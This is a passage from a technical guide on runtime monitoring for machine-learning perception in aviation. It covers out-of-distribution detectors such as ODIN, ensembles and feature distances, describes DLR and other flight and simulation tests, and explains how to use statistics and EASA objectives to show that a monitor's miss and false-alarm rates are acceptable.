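If the shorter lists don't match, the images don't match either, but images whose lists match may still differ in whatever $\pi$ left out. For example, when $\pi$ keeps only the brightness, a snow-covered runway and a clean one that both have a brightness of 190 produce the same list. All these methods are also statistical tests, so they provide evidence for or against a match, never a definite answer.

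Explicit parameters are the simplest choice of $\pi$. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most and keeps those, but it can represent only linear relationships. An autoencoder is more flexible. It is a neural network with an encoder $E$, which compresses the image to a short code, and a decoder $G$, which rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train it to make the rebuilt image match the original, and no labels are needed. Cima and colleagues propose the remaining error on test images as a measure of how much the code preserves. A common detector applies the same error to each new image and raises an alarm when

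$$\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2 > \tau$$

An autoencoder trained on runways should rebuild other scenes badly. But this method can miss plain images, since a smooth field of snow is easy to rebuild even if the training set contained none. The applicant may also struggle to explain an alarm, because it is difficult to establish which codes the permitted images can produce and how often.

Opinions differ on how much an applicant should rely on such a detector. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system with three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position with safety margins, the second compared the neural network's result with that of a conventional vision algorithm, and the third was an autoencoder. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder and did not use it to enforce safety. But Cima and colleagues consider out-of-distribution (OoD) detection essential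 and want the applicant to quantify the probability that it misses something. They also warn against an elaborate monitor, because if it has to be nearly as complex as the function it monitors, the same effort may produce a more reliable function. Both positions favour relying on simple checks as far as possible.

### ODIN and its class scores

ODIN is an early discriminator and a good introduction to discriminators that use a model's scores. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed it for classifiers, which assign each image to one of $N$ classes. ODIN doesn't require retraining the classifier, so it suits a frozen model.

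The classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class. ODIN divides these by a number $T$, called the temperature, and converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

The image's score, $S(x;T)$, is the largest of the $N$ numbers. Classifiers normally use $T = 1$, while ODIN uses values up to 1,000. The invented example below has three classes (runway, taxiway and field).

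| | Familiar runway | Unfamiliar snowfield |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10, 8, 0 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Score at $T = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.965 |
| Score at $T = 1{,}000$ | 0.33467 | 0.33422 |
| Score after perturbation | 0.33487 | 0.33430 |

At $T = 1$, the snowfield gets the higher score. The real runway resembles a taxiway, so the two classes compete, while nothing competes with the top class of the snowfield. At a high temperature, the score is approximately

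$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \bigl(f_{\max}(x) - f_i(x)\bigr)}$$

and depends only on the total lead of the top class over the others. That lead is 12 for the runway and 8 for the snowfield, which reverses the order. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have the larger lead. All scores are then close to $1/N$, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, so they no longer work as statements of confidence. The monitor's arithmetic also has to be precise enough to preserve differences in the fourth decimal place.

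The second step changes the image slightly. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this raises the logarithm of the score by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\rVert_1$, where the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the pixels. The score tends to be more sensitive for familiar images, so their scores rise more. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.0012$ and invented sensitivities of 0.5 for the runway and 0.2 for the snowfield widen the gap between their scores from 0.00044 to 0.00056. According to the survey, the temperature generally contributes more than the perturbation. The perturbation also takes more computation in an aircraft, because the software has to calculate gradients, which a frozen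 model otherwise never needs, and then run the model a second time.

Finally, ODIN compares the new score with a threshold $\delta$ and raises an alarm if $S(\tilde x;T) \le \delta$. With a threshold of 0.3346, ODIN would accept the runway and reject the snowfield.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, while the plain score at $T = 1$ missed 34.7%. With a different network design and the same two collections, ODIN missed 23.4%, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes in a larger collection and tested them on the other 20. ODIN missed between 78% and 81% of those images, hardly better than the plain score, which missed 80% to 84%. A runway with snow over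 its markings is closer to this test than to the first, because most of the image is familiar. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean an average of 90 false alarms among the 1,800 images of a normal approach.

Tuning ODIN also requires examples of the inputs it is supposed to detect. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, though they found that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses $\varepsilon$ using only familiar images, which is more realistic for an applicant who doesn't know what the camera will encounter.

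A more basic obstacle for the runway function is that its model outputs pixel positions and has no classes, so ODIN has no class scores to divide by a temperature. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest ODIN as an option only for the first of their system's two networks, which finds runways in the full image and gives each a confidence. The second network estimates the runway's geometry from a small crop.

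Engineers can still use ODIN without implementing it themselves. MathWorks, an engineering software company, documents a discriminator that uses it with a temperature of 1,000. In the documentation's example, the images treated as unfamiliar are ordinary handwritten digits with the contrast cut to 30%, which a contrast check would detect with far less effort.

### Detectors for a model without classes

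For their second network, Balduzzi and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of models that do the same task. They trained four networks of the same design from different random starting values. Each network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline and how uncertain those estimates are. They chose not to use the runway's four corners as outputs because trees can hide a corner and a small corner error can cause a large altitude error. The designers of the running example would have to consider these problems too.

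For a single output, let network $m$ of $M$ give the estimate $\gamma_m$ with its own predicted standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the average estimate. The ensemble's variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\gamma_m - \bar\gamma)^2$$

The first term reflects how difficult the image is, and the second reflects how much the networks' predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar where the networks had plenty of training data and to diverge elsewhere. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate $V$ as a matrix covering all six outputs, scale it by its typical values in training, and raise an alarm when its size exceeds a threshold.

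The two terms can lead to different decisions. In this invented example, four networks estimate the horizontal position of a runway edge in pixels.

| Image | Estimates | Own standard deviation | Difficulty term | Disagreement term | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 100, 101, 99, 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blurred but permitted | 100, 101, 99, 100 | 6 | 36 | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| Snow over the markings | 90, 106, 98, 106 | 1 | 1 | 44 | 45 |

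A threshold of 30 on $V$ would detect the snow but also raise a false alarm on the blurred image. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention using the disagreement term alone, which would easily separate the two images. The total is still useful for EXP-07, because a pilot should not rely on a very uncertain position, whatever the cause. An applicant could therefore use the disagreement term for the OoD requirement and the total for the confidence requirement.

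An ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake. For example, networks with the same design and training images may all mistake the same snowbank for the runway edge. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to examine how the members' failures differ. However, every member is trained on labelled data, so an applicant at level C has a better chance of getting an ensemble accepted than an autoencoder.

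Another family uses the model's internal features, which are the numbers that a late layer passes to the output layer. Every neural network has them, whether or not it has classes. If $z$ is the feature list for a new image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features over the training images, the Mahalanobis distance is given by

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

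The Mahalanobis distance, $d$, accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image two standard deviations above the mean in both features has $d^2 \approx 4$. An image two above in the first and two below in the second has $d^2 = 80$, although each value alone is equally common. A related method measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. It avoids assuming that the features follow a normal distribution, but requires storing the features of many images on the aircraft.

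Feature methods can detect only what the model's features retain. A model trained on pictures with many kinds of grass beside the runway learns to ignore the grass, and may also ignore snow on it. This is harmless if the runway estimate stays accurate, but if the ODD excludes snow, the method will then fail to detect that the image is outside the ODD.

Aviation work from 2026, such as Valot and colleagues' helicopter function, uses explicit rules first and learned detectors as a supplement. ODIN would not work for that function, which estimates a weight rather than choosing between classes. A camera function also needs a check on the image itself, because Dario and colleagues' position check missed artificial fog. General engineering tools also include learned detectors. For example, MathWorks includes OoD detection in release R2026b of its verification library for neural networks.

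Published rankings of detectors are a poor basis for choosing between them. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that tuning a detector to score well on general metrics is not enough to support a safety claim, and that its design must follow from the intended function and the operational domain. For the runway function, that means comparing candidates on images of snow, glare and unusual runways rather than on collections of everyday photographs.

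### Tests over many flights

Statistical tests compare the operator's records with the distribution in the ODD. For parameters with few dimensions, Cima and colleagues recommend classical goodness-of-fit tests. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes the share of approaches below each value of a parameter and finds the largest gap $D_n$ between the recorded share and the expected one. With $n$ independent approaches and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test reports a mismatch when

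$$D_n > \frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}$$

After 100 approaches, the gap has to exceed about 14 percentage points. The operator needs about 740 approaches before a gap of five points is enough. An operator who tests ten unrelated parameters this way has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in each review, so they should use a stricter limit for each parameter.

EASA gives drift in the inputs from the initial assumptions about the ODD as an example of what the applicant should look for in recorded data, and these tests are suited to finding it. They need complete records of normal flights as well as of alarms.

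### Assigning a check to each parameter

The applicant can take the ODD table one row at a time and stop at the first step that applies:

1. If an independent sensor measures the parameter, or software can calculate it from measured values, use a range or combination rule with a margin for sensor error.
2. If the parameter describes the image, calculate it from the pixels, both for the whole image and around the runway.
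3. If a database or a report gives the value reliably enough before the approach, use a lookup or an operating procedure.
4. If people can label the condition consistently in images from both sides of its limit, train an estimator and give it requirements of its own.
5. Otherwise, put the parameter on a list of those without a check.

A discriminator runs alongside these checks to guard against conditions missing from the ODD. It shouldn't replace the check on a listed parameter unless the developers have tested it on that condition. The operator's statistical tests cover the distribution column of the table but don't replace any check during the approach.

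For the runway function, with some parameters added from the earlier examples, the result might be:

| Parameter | Check | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, glide slope, altitude | Rules on satellite and inertial position | 1 |
| Low sun behind the runway | Sun's direction, calculated from time and position | 1 |
| Brightness, with its higher limit beyond 2 miles | Rule on brightness and measured distance | 2 |
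| Blur from vibration | Lower limit on sharpness | 2 |
| Dirty lens | Low sharpness in the same part of successive images | 2 |
| Parallel runway | Lookup in the airport database | 3 |
| Markings visible | Estimator trained on labelled images | 4 |
| Patches of fog on the approach path | None, if the developers lack enough images of real fog | 5 |
| Water on the camera that distorts the image but leaves it sharp | None | 5 |

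For each parameter left on the list, the applicant can restrict the operation or extend the training data until the ODD covers the condition. If neither is possible, the safety assessment should assume that the monitor misses every departure. With the earlier figures for a "major" failure, where half of undetected departures lead to the failure condition, such a departure may occur in no more than one approach in 50,000. Patches of fog are far more common than that at many airports, so the function would have to be prohibited there whenever fog is likely.

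## Test results from monitors built for flight

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flown an ODD monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the flights. A downward-facing camera films the landing site, and a neural network draws a box around each person it finds. The air taxi must not land if anyone is in the way. The monitor checks whether the flight conditions and the image match those DLR designed the network for.

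| Parameter | OD | ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The OD also requires daylight and good weather. The team set the ODD limits from its training data and engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels when seen from higher up. High speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes how people look from above.

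### From the ODD to RTLola

RTLola is a language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola specification names the incoming data and lists the conditions, called triggers, that raise an alarm. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, show how to generate such a specification from an ODD. Engineers enter the ODD's limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file, and a script turns each limit into a trigger. Altitude, for example, has alarm limits at 20 and 50 metres and warning limits at 25 and 45 metres.

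An engineer still has to do one step by hand, which is to match the names in the drone's logs to the ODD parameters, because the software writes dozens of log files with their own names for each quantity. Units and reference points also differ, with altitude given in metres above the ground in the ODD but in millimetres above sea level in the log. In the published example, the alarm limits end up at 200 and 230 metres, which fits a ground elevation of 180 metres.

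If an engineer forgot to convert the units, the monitor would compare 210,000 with 230 and raise an alarm throughout every flight, so the mistake would be easy to spot. Entering the ground elevation 10 metres too high would make the monitor accept flight at up to 60 metres, and this error might go unnoticed. DLR reduced this risk in the flight tests by calculating the height above ground from a terrain map.

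The team replayed logs from real flights through RTLola, which reported an altitude violation. It also simulated an airliner with an ODD of 10,000 to 15,000 feet and changed the autopilot's targets to force the aircraft out of the ODD. These runs show that the conversion works, but they give no error rates. RTLola specifications can also run on board, so engineers can use the same rules in flight that they check against logs.

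Some conditions, such as cloudiness, may have no sensor. Torens and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot safely use the learned function if nothing else can determine whether such a condition holds. This is stricter than the approach in the runway example, where the safety assessment assumes that the monitor misses every such departure from the operational design domain.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

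The flown system had separate sub-monitors for altitude, speed, camera angle and position. The position monitor compared the drone's position with the four zones and with a tube around its planned route. Keeping the drone over familiar ground also limits what appears in the camera images, since trees, cars and houses would make them harder to process. The monitor correctly tracked the drone from zone to zone. A timer for each waypoint also showed that the drone reached one late and never came close enough to the last.

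A second monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and share of pixels on an edge, and compared these with their distributions in the training images. A safety switch treated the network's boxes as trustworthy only when neither monitor raised an alarm.

DLR flew the drone twelve times in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images, with mannequins in place of people. The team kept the route the same but varied the altitude, speed and camera angle. Six flights had settings outside the ODD: one at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, one at 15 m/s, two with the camera tilted by 45°, and one both too low and too fast.

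The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that matched a labelled object, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Excluding images outside the ODD cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. This is good evidence that the limits separate easier conditions from harder ones, but the comparison gives neither a missed-detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the monitor itself. Torens and colleagues also do not report how many of the 587 images the limits excluded, so the loss of availability is unknown.

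The flights outside the ODD also went far beyond its limits, with the high flight 30 metres above the altitude limit and the tilted cameras 35° past the angle limit. No flight was planned just beyond the limits, such as at 52 metres or 12°, where a small sensor error could change the monitor's decision. The remaining 13% of missed mannequins were inside the ODD, where the monitor should not raise an alert, so an air taxi would need another safeguard against those misses.

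For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure fell. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never dropped below 0.1 in the normal images, so any alarm limit between those values would have separated the two sets perfectly. However, the team found this gap by examining the images after the flight, and it tried only one strength of blur. A smooth surface such as fresh snow could also lower the edge measure when the camera is working normally.

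The tests did not include real people, darkness or bad weather. The network and the monitor ran on the same computer, although the team acknowledges that certification may require independent hardware. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so a person had to act on its results, which appeared on the video sent to the ground.

DLR is now working on simulating the missing conditions. Torens and Gupta describe software that generates rain, snow, fog and varying daylight, and they plan to use it for scenarios at the edges of the ODD. They have not yet reported error rates.

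### Three kinds of monitor on one runway model

Dario and colleagues, whose approach cone was the earlier example of an ODD, tested several monitors on the same runway model. Besides ODD monitors, they describe two other kinds. OoD monitors examine only the input, while out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors examine the model's internal features or outputs for signs that its answer is wrong.

Under this scheme, ODIN and the feature-distance methods are OMS monitors, although most of the literature calls them OoD detectors. Dario and colleagues argue that an alarm from these methods is ambiguous, since the image may be unusual or the model may have made an error on a normal one. The distinction is useful to an applicant because DA-02 calls for detecting OoD data, not errors.

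The model draws a box around the runway but does not locate the runway's corners. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The test used different runways because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would have made the test too easy. The model counts as wrong on an image if it misses the runway, places the box too inaccurately or adds a false box. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

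The ODD monitor compared the recorded position and attitude with the approach cone. The OoD monitor used DLR's four image properties and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor stored the ranges of the model's internal values for correct detections and rejected images that produced values outside those ranges.

Dario and colleagues measure three shares of all test images. The safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost is the share that the model got right but the monitor rejected. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

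| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OoD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OoD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

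With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, but they achieve this by rejecting 41% of the images. The model is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept, compared with about 20.2% if the same number had been rejected at random. The OMS monitor is the most selective, since the model got 38% of the images it rejected wrong, compared with about 22% for each of the other two.

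The availability cost includes correct ODD alarms on images where the model happened to find the runway, so it differs from a false-alarm rate. The ODD monitor received exact positions from the image generator, so its result leaves out the sensor errors that a real monitor would have.

The position limits made much less difference here than the flight limits did in the DLR tests, possibly because many of the images outside the cone were close to it, whereas DLR flew far beyond the flight limits. To justify an ODD limit, an applicant should therefore publish the model's error rate at several distances on both sides of it.

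### Whether ODD checks and OoD detectors reject the same images

For the most part, they do not. Together the ODD and OoD monitors rejected 34.9% of the images, so the share that both rejected is

$$20.5\% + 19.1\% - 34.9\% = 4.7\%$$

If the two decisions were independent, the overlap would be 20.5% × 19.1%, or 3.9%. The monitors therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance, and more than three quarters of the images outside the cone passed the OoD check. One monitor cannot replace the other, which supports EASA's choice to list them separately in DA-02.

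The safety gains of the two monitors nearly add up when they are combined, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The monitors do complement each other in what they reject, but two monitors that rejected images at random at the same rates would also have nearly additive gains, with a combined gain of about 7% against the 7.4% measured. The better argument for using both is that each detects conditions the other cannot.

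A second experiment shows this more clearly. Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, including the artificial fog mentioned earlier, at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could detect none of the five alterations. The table gives the share of altered images that the OoD monitor rejected, with the model's error rate in brackets.

| Alteration | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
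| Noise | 100% (32%) | 100% (60%) | 100% (82%) |
| Brightness | 81% (28%) | 98% (45%) | 100% (61%) |
| Defocus | 34% (25%) | 100% (42%) | 100% (62%) |
| Fog | 40% (24%) | 79% (26%) | 95% (29%) |
| Frosted blur | 20% (27%) | 19% (39%) | 72% (41%) |

The ODD excludes fog, so every foggy image should raise an alarm, but the OoD monitor missed 60% of the images with light fog and 5% of those with strong fog. Frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, is more worrying because at medium strength it almost doubled the model's error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more of the blurred images than of the unaltered ones. Measures such as average brightness and the number of edges can stay within their usual ranges even when the shapes in an image are distorted. The OMS monitor did little better, rejecting 17% of the blurred images.

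The OoD monitor also rejected about 18% of the unaltered images inside the cone, which would be more than 300 of the 1,800 images in a three-minute approach. If the developers excluded the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of the four properties, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The higher rate suggests that 22 runways were too few to represent 79 others. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of such monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

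### Checks on the corners and on internal features

A group at Stanford has tested two other kinds of monitor on models that locate the corners of the runway, as in the running example. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The model predicts the position of each corner and a standard deviation for it. The software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. A large mismatch between the predicted and calculated corners means that no possible view of the runway fits the predictions.

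Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude use up six, which leaves two to check. If $r_i$ is the mismatch in coordinate $i$, corrected for the fit, and $\sigma_i$ is its predicted standard deviation, the test value is

$$s = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the chance that $s$ exceeds a limit $t$ on a normal image is $e^{-t/2}$. A limit of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The earlier target of one false alarm in 180,000 images requires a limit of 24.2.

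These rates depend heavily on the predicted standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues found that their predictions were slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, the limit of 24.2 would give one false alarm in about 4,500 images, 40 times the target. The calculation also assumes that very large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies, and 1,261 validation images are too few to confirm this.

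The team tested the check by adding an artificial error of 184 metres to the position of the runway's far end in the model's normal predictions. The resulting values of $s$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. Smaller errors would be harder to detect, and the check misses errors that shift all four corners together in a way that fits another aircraft position, because $s$ stays small. This check on outputs is therefore closer to EXP-06 than to the input monitoring in EXP-05.

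The second Stanford monitor examines the model's internal features, which Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) break down into 512 recurring patterns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Some patterns respond to the runway's structure and others to the style of the image, such as haze or colour. The team separates the two by checking which patterns behave alike across images from two simulators and two satellite sources. The monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the model has found enough of a runway to support its output.

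On an artificial data set, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of acceptable and unacceptable images 96% of the time. This figure does not determine the monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would miss about 44% of unacceptable images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method's main advantage is that engineers can look at the patterns behind an alarm, which is difficult with an autoencoder.

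Error rates against a known ODD are available for functions that don't use images. Christensen and colleagues repeated their collision-avoidance test on the network that gives turning advice. Their method rejected 54% of the valid points, compared with 41% on the network for climb and descent advice. Their figures imply that it accepted fewer than 3% of the points outside the ODD on either network. As with the runway images, the false alarms came largely from gaps in the data.

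### Two earlier studies

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, built an autoencoder monitor into a prototype automatic taxiing system to give each camera image a confidence score in real time. They published scores for a few example scenes, including skid marks and the end of the runway, but no error rates. The scores roughly followed how common each scene was in the training data. Such a monitor can therefore raise an alarm at the end of a runway, which is a rare view but a legitimate place to taxi.

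In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) measured how monitors affected the safety of a whole system. Their software looks for a place where a failing drone can land, and a monitor accepts or rejects each candidate. If it rejects all of them, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The simplest monitor runs the neural network again on a sharper image of the candidate area. The most elaborate adds a rule for uncertain pixels and repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off.

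In a test with a simulated camera fault that shifts pixels, the elaborate monitor missed 18% of unsafe areas, compared with 30% for the simple one. But it also rejected 27% of safe areas instead of 14%, and it improved the safety of the drone's final choice by an average of only 0.053, compared with 0.134 for the simple monitor, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The elaborate monitor added about 42 seconds of computation per image, a long time for a drone in an emergency, while the simple one added about 2 seconds.

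### Which tests used new conditions

A monitor can look much better than it is if its developers set the alarm limits using the same conditions as the test. The camera tests differ considerably in this respect.

| Test | Basis for the monitor's settings | Test conditions | New to the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR flight limits | Training data and judgement | Flights far outside the limits | Yes |
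| DLR tape test | No edge limit fixed in advance | One flight with tape | Blur was new, but the team saw the gap afterwards |
| Dario and colleagues | Images of 22 runways | 79 other runways and 15 alterations | Yes |
| Stanford corner check | Random selection of images | Remaining images with an artificial error | Error was new, but runways could recur |
| Stanford feature monitor | Runway image collection | Artificial set from the same collection | At most partly |
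| Guerin and colleagues | Best of several settings on the test images | 70 images with and without five alterations | Only partly |

The runway study by Dario and colleagues is the most informative of these because they tested on new runways with new alterations and set the alarm limits from the training images. Its poor availability figures are therefore more believable than the better results reported elsewhere. However, the training and test images came from the same synthetic source. The team left out the collection's real footage because the model had never trained on any.

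In the collision-avoidance study's forbidden-region test, described earlier, supplying examples from that region cut wrong acceptances by a factor of nearly eight. Only the rate without those examples indicates how the method might handle a condition that nobody anticipated. Both rates come from data produced in the same way as the recordings, and the team did not test a change between development and operation.

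*LARD 2.0* (2026), a newer version of the runway collection, makes a stricter test possible for cameras. It sets out experiments in which developers train a runway detector on all image sources except one, and it separates runways inside the ODD from an "extended" group near its boundary. The experiments concern the detector, but a team could also set a monitor's alarm limits using all sources except one, then measure its false alarms on the source left out.

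## Showing that the monitor works well enough

An assessor has to decide whether results like these are good enough. The decision depends on which error rates are acceptable, what data the applicant tested on, how rigorously the applicant developed the monitor, how independent the monitor is of the model, and how the safety assessment accounts for its errors. In Issue 2, EASA covers most of these points in nine anticipated MOCs under Objective SA-01, the initial safety assessment. Objective LM-13 covers some of the test data.

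### Acceptable error rates

As in EXP-05, EASA sets no missed-detection or false-alarm rate for the monitor in the nine MOCs or in LM-13. Its standard is that a whole system with a learned part should operate at least as safely as a traditional system. The applicant has to work out these rates from that standard.

In the earlier example for a "major" failure, one approach in 500 left the domain, half of the undetected departures led to the failure condition, and the monitor could miss at most 1%. Comparison with existing equipment can be stricter. Suppose the runway function replaces a conventional landing aid that misleads the pilot on one approach in a million. To do no worse, the monitor may miss at most

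$$m \le \frac{10^{-6}}{\frac{1}{500}\times\frac{1}{2}} = 0.1\%$$

A false alarm removes the guidance when nothing is wrong. The pilot loses a display but isn't misled, so the safety assessment will usually treat this as a separate, less severe failure condition. If the condition is "minor", no numerical limit applies, and the applicant has to base the acceptable rate on what pilots will tolerate, such as the one false alarm in 100 approaches assumed earlier. The applicant should check this classification at the lowest height of use, because a pilot whose display goes blank at 150 feet has little time to switch to another means of landing.

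### Sampling outside the domain

False alarms are fairly easy to measure. An airline could run the camera and monitor on scheduled flights without showing pilots the results, and the normal approaches would be a fair sample of that airline's operation. About 300 independent approaches without a false alarm would show, at 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100 approaches.

Missed detections have no comparable source of data. The conditions outside the domain include night, snow, a cracked lens and conditions nobody has thought of. Any collection of images of these conditions is limited to what the team could imagine, find or simulate. Nobody knows how often each condition will occur in service, so the team cannot draw a representative sample.

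The team can still draw conclusions about the kinds of case it does sample. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of them, it catches all of $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%, which would just meet the requirement in the first example. The 0.1% requirement would take about 3,000 cases. A few misses need not be fatal if the team planned a larger test from the start:

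| Misses in the test | Independent cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A good monitor can easily fail the smallest of these tests. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the requirement permits, it has only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without a miss. A 90% chance requires a true miss rate of about 0.035%.

The 1% limit also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the team tested 100 approaches each at dusk, in low sun and in fog. The limit for each condition alone is about 3%. At an airport where fog accounts for 90% of exits from the domain, a miss rate of 2.7% would still be consistent with the perfect test result.

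Conditions missing from the test are a bigger problem. If they make up a share $u$ of the departures in service, the monitor might miss all of them, so the most that the applicant can say is

$$m \le (1-u)\,m_{\text{tested}} + u$$

If 5% of departures from the operational design domain are of an untested kind ($u$ = 5%), the upper limit on the miss rate is about 6%, and testing a million more dusk approaches could not bring it below 5%. An applicant who needs a 1% miss rate therefore has to show that less than 1% of departures are of an untested kind. No test of the detector can show that, so the evidence has to come from experts and records of real operations.

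The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses such records to estimate the share of future departures that will be of a kind not yet seen. Reviewers sort the recorded departures into kinds, count the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of departures. If 400 recorded departures include four kinds that occurred once, the estimate is 1%, which would use up the whole allowance even if the monitor caught every known kind. People have to find these departures by reviewing whole flights, because a list of alarms would leave out the departures the monitor missed.

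Successive video frames do not count as independent cases. Twenty night approaches of three minutes each yield 36,000 images. If the monitor catches them all and the team treats them as independent, the limit on the miss rate is 0.008%. If the monitor always catches either every image of an approach or none, the team has only 20 cases, and the limit is 14%. Between these extremes, with $k$ images per approach and a correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the effective number of cases is roughly

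$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the 36,000 images to about 200 cases.

According to Cima and colleagues, an isolated error in a learned model may affect one frame and disappear in the next, because changing a single pixel can be enough to remove it. Where training data were scarce, however, an error on one frame makes an error on the next more likely. They think much the same statistical analysis applies to an OoD detector as to the model it monitors. Training data are scarce outside the domain almost by definition, so it is safest to count approaches rather than frames.

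### Test cases under LM-13

LM-13 covers the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions. EASA wants the applicant to test the model on three groups of cases:

- Edge cases, corner cases and other unusual points inside the ODD. For computer vision, EASA mentions weather such as snow and fog.
- OoD cases.
- Adversarial cases, which do not come from the requirements but may disturb the constituent's behaviour.

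EASA lets the applicant choose which OoD cases to test and how many, and sets no pass mark. The objective also concerns the model, so an applicant could satisfy it without measuring how often the monitor detects those cases. But running the monitor on the same images takes little extra work and shows how often the model is wrong while the monitor raises no alarm, which is the combination that matters for safety.

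Before doing so, the team has to label each case as inside or outside its own ODD. Fog is inside the domain in EASA's example, where the model should cope with it and the monitor should not raise an alarm, but outside the domain for the runway function, where the monitor should raise one. A team that borrows foggy images from another project therefore has to set new expected results for them.

For adversarial cases, EASA suggests using optimisation software to search for an input on which the model fails. A team could test the monitor the same way, by searching for changes to a snowy image that keep it from raising the alarm. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, promising for LM-13 but so far limited to local evaluations. Such a proof might cover every small change to one snowy image, but it would not cover images of other snowfalls.

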